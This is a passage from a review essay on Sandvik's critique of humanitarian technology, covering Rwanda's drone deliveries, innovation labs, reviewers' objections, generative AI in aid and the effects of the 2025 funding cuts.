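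*Drones in Humanitarian Action* (2016), a guide by Soesilo, Meier and colleagues, partly supports this view. It found that rules on drones were often missing, or so demanding that aid organisations could hardly meet them in an emergency. But Lockhart and colleagues quote its statement that companies could test prototypes in countries "where regulations are more favourable", which is close to what Sandvik had argued. A Zipline representative told them that permission took less than two years in Rwanda but would have taken five to ten in most countries. So the rules were strict, but a company with the government's backing could get through them unusually fast.

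Rwanda is also the best evidence that drones can be more than a publicity exercise. Zipline began delivering blood there by drone in 2016, and by 2019 the country had the most extensive drone delivery network in the world. According to Lockhart and colleagues, the system cost more than delivery by road, but it cut the share of stored blood that went to waste from 6% to 0.3%. Remote clinics could also keep less blood in reserve.

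That is a real benefit, and by then Rwanda's government was paying for a service rather than hosting a test. But the benefit doesn't show that the money was well spent. When Zipline expanded to Ghana in 2019, critics said the health system could have made better use of the money, for example by buying ambulances. This is the resource problem from the 2017 taxonomy, which applies even when the drones work perfectly.

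Sandvik also wrote that Africa was relatively unable to resist outsiders' projects. This study doesn't refute that, because a strict aviation authority can make flights safer without giving the people underneath any say. Rwanda's government could certainly object for itself. It initially opposed the UN's surveillance drones in Congo because it didn't want Africa to become "a laboratory for foreign intelligence devices". A few years later it invited Zipline in. It is much less clear that ordinary Rwandans could have objected to either, given how tightly the state controls the country.

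In a 2016 survey of aid workers that The Cipher Brief reports, only about one respondent in ten had used drones in humanitarian work. Of the respondents, 60% liked the idea and 22% didn't. Some of the sceptics suspected that drones were an excuse to spend money on expensive toys.

### Ethics in the innovation labs

The last chapter is about the DEPP Innovation Labs, an attempt to do better that supported local innovations in Bangladesh, Jordan, Kenya and the Philippines. The labs were part of the disaster-preparedness programme, and Sandvik was their ethics adviser.

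In *Local culture and everyday practice*, Sandvik asks what it means to make innovation local, beyond paying for a lab in the field. One difficulty is that a lab continues to fund some people's ideas and stops funding others, whereas a traditional aid project might give every family on a street the same blanket. The neighbours can see whose ideas were dropped, so someone who has spent months on an idea may lose standing as well as money.

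A lab that invites ideas also raises hopes, most of which it will have to disappoint. It needs to tell people early how it chooses between ideas and when the funding might stop. It should also settle who owns an idea, in case somebody else later makes a product from one the lab dropped. If residents supply ideas but have no influence over these decisions, their participation is only token, a problem Düchting lists among the book's themes.

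Sandvik proposes making ethics part of a lab's everyday practice. This seems sensible, because a statement of principles is little help to a lab manager who has to tell a team that its funding is ending. But it leaves the hardest question to donors, who decide how much money there is and how soon they want results.

As an adviser, Sandvik could watch these decisions from the inside, and she had helped with the 2016 drone guide, so she knows the people she criticises and the pressures on them. But an adviser also has some reason to believe that ethics advice works. The publisher's description of *Humanitarian extractivism* mentions talk of "ethics-washing", where a project uses ethics to look responsible without changing much. An adviser can contribute to this without meaning to, and the people whose ideas the labs dropped may be better able to judge whether it happened here.

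## What reviewers accepted and disputed

Reviewers have largely accepted Sandvik's account of how aid agencies take data and put people at risk. In a short note for the *Journal of Peace Research*, Düchting, of the Centre for Humanitarian Action, agrees that agencies experimented on a massive scale while neglecting the risks. Düchting praises Sandvik for drawing on past cases and her own experience in a field that keeps changing, and raises no objections. *Medicine, Conflict and Survival* also published a review of *Humanitarian Extractivism* in 2024.

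The most searching review is Fast's February 2026 essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*. Fast, a scholar who has also worked in aid policy and operations, reviews Sandvik's book together with Fleur Johns's *#Help* (2023) and Mirca Madianou's *Technocolonialism* (2025). She finds all three books convincing, but she thinks that they pick cases that make technology look bad and that they give aid workers too little to act on.

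### Did the books pick the worst cases?

Fast points out that the books discuss many of the same systems. Besides the IrisGuard and Palantir partnerships, all three cover WFP's SCOPE and its link to UNHCR's biometric data. Someone who reads all three might think they have seen three separate bodies of evidence, when much of it overlaps. Only the largest and richest agencies have these systems. Fast also asks about the absence of cases where feedback improved a response or a digital link made one faster.

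Fast's own examples come from the West African Ebola outbreak. In one, reports were missing from health workers who had no phone credit. In the other, aid organisations used a text-message platform to share information about rumours about the disease. This let them respond quickly by text and on community radio, and change how they worked. Fast admits that some digital projects in the same outbreak put patients and their families at risk.

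*Lost in digital translation*, by an adviser at the ICRC, mentions other benefits: telemedicine for people with severe war injuries in places that specialists can't reach, and digital cash, which costs less to deliver and lets people decide what to buy.

How much this weakens Sandvik's argument depends on what she is claiming. A few bad cases are enough to show that extraction happens, but she calls it "a central aspect of the digital transformation", which is hard to show by looking mostly at projects that went wrong. In her defence, PRIMES and SCOPE hold records on many millions of people, so they are not marginal. Fast's two Ebola examples show that phones are useful in an epidemic, but neither needed an iris scan, so Sandvik can accept them and still object to large biometric databases.

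Fast also argues that some benefits appear only decades later. Historians have relied on the archives of the ICRC and UNHCR, including individual refugees' files. Digitised records of deaths can help prosecute human rights abuses. She imagines an agency deleting refugees' biometrics but keeping an archival record, so their descendants could trace how the family moved.

This is a sensible compromise, since descendants would have little use for fingerprints. But a persecutor may still be able to identify a refugee if the file gives a name, a home village and a list of relatives. Such an archive would have to stay closed for a long time, and some refugees might still prefer that no record be kept.

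### What should an aid worker do differently?

Fast's second objection is that each book is an unfinished critique. It comes from her experience of policy meetings where people dismissed research as "too academic", and of academics who criticised aid workers without acknowledging the pressures they face. She offers Mareike Schomerus's *Lives amid Violence*, which ends with concrete suggestions for people who work in development, as a better model. Giving up digital tools altogether seems impossible to her, and she fears a future in which people have even less data protection than they do now.

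The only concrete solution she names is the deletion requests in Ukraine, where aid recipients have demanded the "right to be forgotten". She takes the example from a chapter by Timothy Charlton and Cassie Jiun Seo on how data protection law can reshape aid. A legal right is attractive because it doesn't depend on an agency's goodwill, but it would be harder to use against a UN agency with immunity from national courts.

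Sandvik's reply, as far as she has one, is that she keeps working with the sector. Fast interprets her description of herself as an insider and critical friend this way, and her later work is consistent with that reading. In *Framing Humanitarian AI Conversations*, Sandvik (2024) addresses practitioners and policymakers as well as academics, and complains that discussions of AI ethics in aid are too similar and too open-ended. She sorts them into four frames: perspectives on technology, "AI imaginaries", experimentation and ethics. These frames could improve meetings, but they don't establish whether a country director should buy an iris scanner. Any advice she gives organisations directly also reaches only those that ask for it.

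Fast gives a better reply when she concedes that many practical fixes "only scratch at the surface of harm" and can't by themselves transform a system that is deeply colonial or extractive. For example, an agency could process every deletion request and still require an iris scan before handing out food.

That is true, but it can also become an excuse for never proposing anything. If an agency deletes a family's record before hackers break in, the family is safer, even if nothing else about the system changes.

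### Three books on the same systems

Madianou has the best evidence about the people who receive aid. Her research for *Technocolonialism* began with a year of ethnography after Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in 2013, and she spent more than a decade on fieldwork and desk research, according to York's (2026) review of the book. Sandvik knows the agencies better than the recipients, and builds her argument from projects and organisations. Johns studies what she calls interfaces, such as digital maps and dashboards, through which people and machines exchange information.

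They also see the cause of harm differently. When an agency scans a refugee's iris, Sandvik is mainly concerned with what it takes and what happens to that afterwards. Madianou asks why the agency suspected the refugee. She compares UNHCR's search for people who register twice with colonial officials who introduced fingerprinting because they suspected local people of claiming pensions twice. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but welfare offices in rich countries also look for double claims, so suspicion alone doesn't show that a practice is colonial.

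Madianou's advantage is that she can explain why organisations full of self-critical people change so little. In her account, aid works like a machine that invites criticism, absorbs it and carries on. Some aid workers have invited her to events to help them do better. She is less convincing when she argues that feedback channels mainly satisfy donors and silence people left out of aid distributions. This surely happens, but in the Ebola outbreak, information about what people were saying did change the response.

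She also pays more attention to resistance. After the typhoon, people left off aid lists bombarded community leaders with text messages. York wished this part of the book were longer.

Johns can explain how digital aid goes wrong when nobody has been registered. One of her cases is MIND, a UN tool that combined satellite images, news, social media posts and other sources into a picture of a disaster. That picture can miss people who don't post anything. Sandvik's concept of the digital body helps little with this problem, because people missing from the data have no records that could be stolen. Johns also worries that nobody in particular is responsible for acting on an emergency that everyone can watch on a screen.

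In her review of *#Help*, Wong (2024) objects that Johns overstates the change, since the existence of MIND doesn't prove that data have replaced work on the ground. Wong also thinks Johns discusses contracts too late in the book, although they determine who may collect and use the data.

Sandvik is the best of the three on what happens to one person's record over time, including after the emergency is over.

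None of the three is strong on remedies. Johns deliberately avoids arguing for reform. Madianou wants people to reimagine humanitarianism, design its technology from the bottom up and organise in solidarity with those affected. Fast finds this too vast to be much use. York draws a simpler and more practical lesson from Madianou, that agencies piloting biometrics or AI in camps should halt some of these experiments altogether.

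### Who has used the argument

The book has reached aid workers, including Morten Tønnessen-Krokan of the Norwegian Red Cross and Anand Nair of the Norwegian Refugee Council, who joined PRIO's launch panel. Their participation doesn't show that either organisation has changed how it registers people. Sandvik also lectured on the book in Quebec in October 2024, and Université Laval (2024) advertised the talk with a summary of the book's case against databases and drones.

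*Lost in digital translation* is a better sign that insiders take such criticism seriously. It argues that providers and their partners get most of the opportunities from digital aid, while recipients carry most of the risks. This is close to Sandvik's thesis, and it comes from inside the organisation that suffered the 2022 data breach.

Among academics, Ahearn applies Sandvik's ideas to phone apps meant to help refugees cope with trauma. Ahearn extends the digital body to "mental prints", the attitudes and thoughts that an app can record. This is a useful addition because people may reveal more to such an app than at a registration desk. But Ahearn counts these apps as wearables, which stretches the word. Ahearn also cites Sandvik's 2019 work for the claim that companies regularly sell sensitive data to third parties, but the Khushi Baby case doesn't show this. Ahearn didn't interview anyone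 who used the apps, and acknowledges that doing so would have strengthened the paper.

### Generative AI as an experiment

Sandvik had already moved on to generative AI, which produces text and images, a month before the book came out. Sandvik and Lidén (2023), in *Ungovernable or Humanitarian Experimentation?*, argue that its use in aid is "inherently experimental". They write that earlier AI automated the analysis, while generative AI also automates the choice of data and the presentation of the results, which makes it harder to trace mistakes or foresee harm.

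Sandvik and Lidén see data protection rules as a start, but they note that new laws arrive slowly and that many humanitarians dislike regulation. The law of war barely covers the everyday running of aid. Even good laws might not make agencies answer to the people they serve, because agencies have long been more accountable to donors. So they want humanitarians to take responsibility for the experiment themselves. In *Generative AI*, an abstract for a conference roundtable, Sandvik adds that the technology will change how aid organisations govern as well as which tools they use.

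This goes further than her 2017 article, which reserved the word "experiment" for unproven tools used on people in crisis. A chatbot that tells asylum seekers which deadline applies to them fits that definition, because a wrong answer could make them lose their case, but one that tidies up a funding proposal hardly does. Calling both experiments makes it harder to see which uses need a trial first.

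Sandvik (2025) has a stronger case when she describes the adoption of AI as rapid and unplanned in *Calibrating AI/d talk*, and surveys support her. About 70% of aid workers reported using AI every week in a 2025 study, while fewer than a quarter of organisations had a formal policy, according to LSE's report for the Austrian Red Cross (2026). A follow-up survey in January 2026 drew 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries. Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) concludes from it that individual use of commercial tools still exceeds what organisations are ready for.

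People who answer a survey about AI may use it more than their colleagues do, but the gap is large enough to worry about. An aid worker who pastes a refugee's case notes into a personal chatbot account may be giving them to a company that has no contract with the agency, which would be extraction that nobody at headquarters had decided on.

### What the aid cuts changed

International humanitarian funding fell by 20% in 2025 and has shrunk by almost a third since 2023, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026). The United States gave $2.5 billion towards the UN's global appeal in 2025, down from $11 billion the year before, as Humanitarian Action's *Under fire and under pressure* reports.

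Agencies cut their data work along with their other work. At the start of 2026, UNHCR and the UN's migration agency, IOM, reported losing around 40% of their data-related staff, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Changes to data availability on HDX in 2025* (2026). WFP's data collectors made about a third fewer in-person visits to check food prices. IOM had to cancel the contracts of more than 100 data collectors in Sudan.

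This is some evidence against the idea that aid data are a valuable commodity. If companies badly wanted the data, one might expect some to pay for the collection to continue. Instead, WFP's Bauer appealed to donors to prevent the collapse of interviews with vulnerable families. The evidence isn't decisive, because much of the lost data consisted of price surveys and population figures, which worry Sandvik less than biometrics do.

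The American aid cuts may strengthen Sandvik's argument about power. *A Year After USAID* (Powell and Badiee, 2026) recalls a 2025 warning that the cuts would leave some countries without access to their own digital health data. If a health ministry can lose its patients' records when a foreign donor stops paying, it never had much control over them. Old records also stay in agencies' databases after the people who guarded and corrected them have left, and Fast worries about who will now pay to protect them.

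Bauer wants UN agencies to save money by pooling their data experts and sharing crisis data in real time. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026) also favours consolidation, "with appropriate safeguards". This plan would add to the centralisation of vulnerability if it were applied to names and fingerprints, though there is little danger in sharing food prices.

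### The agencies' case for AI

With fewer staff and growing needs, many agencies hope that AI can fill part of the gap. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (Vinck and Pham, 2026) lists translation, summaries and interview analysis among its uses. KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform for aid work, already offers AI transcription, translation and analysis of recorded answers, according to Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026). The platform is also developing automated interviewers that ask follow-up questions. Agencies might be able to use long answers that nobody had time to read, but they would also turn more of what people say into data.

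Other uses fit the extraction thesis less well. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) reports that WFP is preparing to test a truck that a driver can steer from a safe place through the most dangerous part of a route. WFP commissioned the truck after losing drivers, and field trials are due in Uganda in 2028. The truck doesn't need personal records of the people who receive the food, and managing aid from a distance would in this case protect local staff rather than expose them.

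The same report describes DISHA, a UN project that uses anonymised phone data to see where people go in a disaster. Its partners include Google and McKinsey. Phone data is better suited to this than to tracing Ebola infections, because phones can show a crowd moving. In a war, though, a map of where people are fleeing could help whoever is chasing them, even if it contains no names.

The fullest defence comes from Annan (2026), the research chief of the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid charity. In *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, Annan argues that aid agencies have a moral reason to use AI when clinics are closing and vaccines aren't being delivered. Annan also accepts much of what critics like Sandvik say, including that people in crisis have the least power to refuse a technology and "should never be anyone's test case".

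The IRC spent six months testing an AI assistant in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya before using it with clients of Signpost, its information service for people in crisis. Staff scored the assistant's answers on how safe they were and how well they suited the client and people who had been through trauma. The share that passed rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Roughly one answer in four still failed, so a person had to check every response, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model. The IRC says it publishes its failures as well as its successes.

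This is close to what Sandvik and her co-authors asked for in 2017, and much better than testing a product on refugees first. Some of the IRC's other figures are still forecasts. Its teaching assistant in Nigeria should cost about $0.20 per child, but that figure doesn't show whether the children learn more. A project in Somalia that uses satellite images to find unvaccinated children could reach 10 to 20% more of them, but Annan wrote in October that the pilots had not started.

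Companies are involved here too, so the contracts matter as much as they do for biometrics. The International Rescue Committee, for example, has received money, computing power or technical help from Google.org, Cisco and Anthropic, among others.

The main safeguard is the person who checks the answers, which works well as long as that person has time to notice the bad ones. An agency that adopted AI because it was short of staff will be tempted to let the assistant answer without review. The IRC says it will allow this only where a system has proven reliable. It has piloted its newer AI agents in eight countries, and in some places they already deal with users directly.
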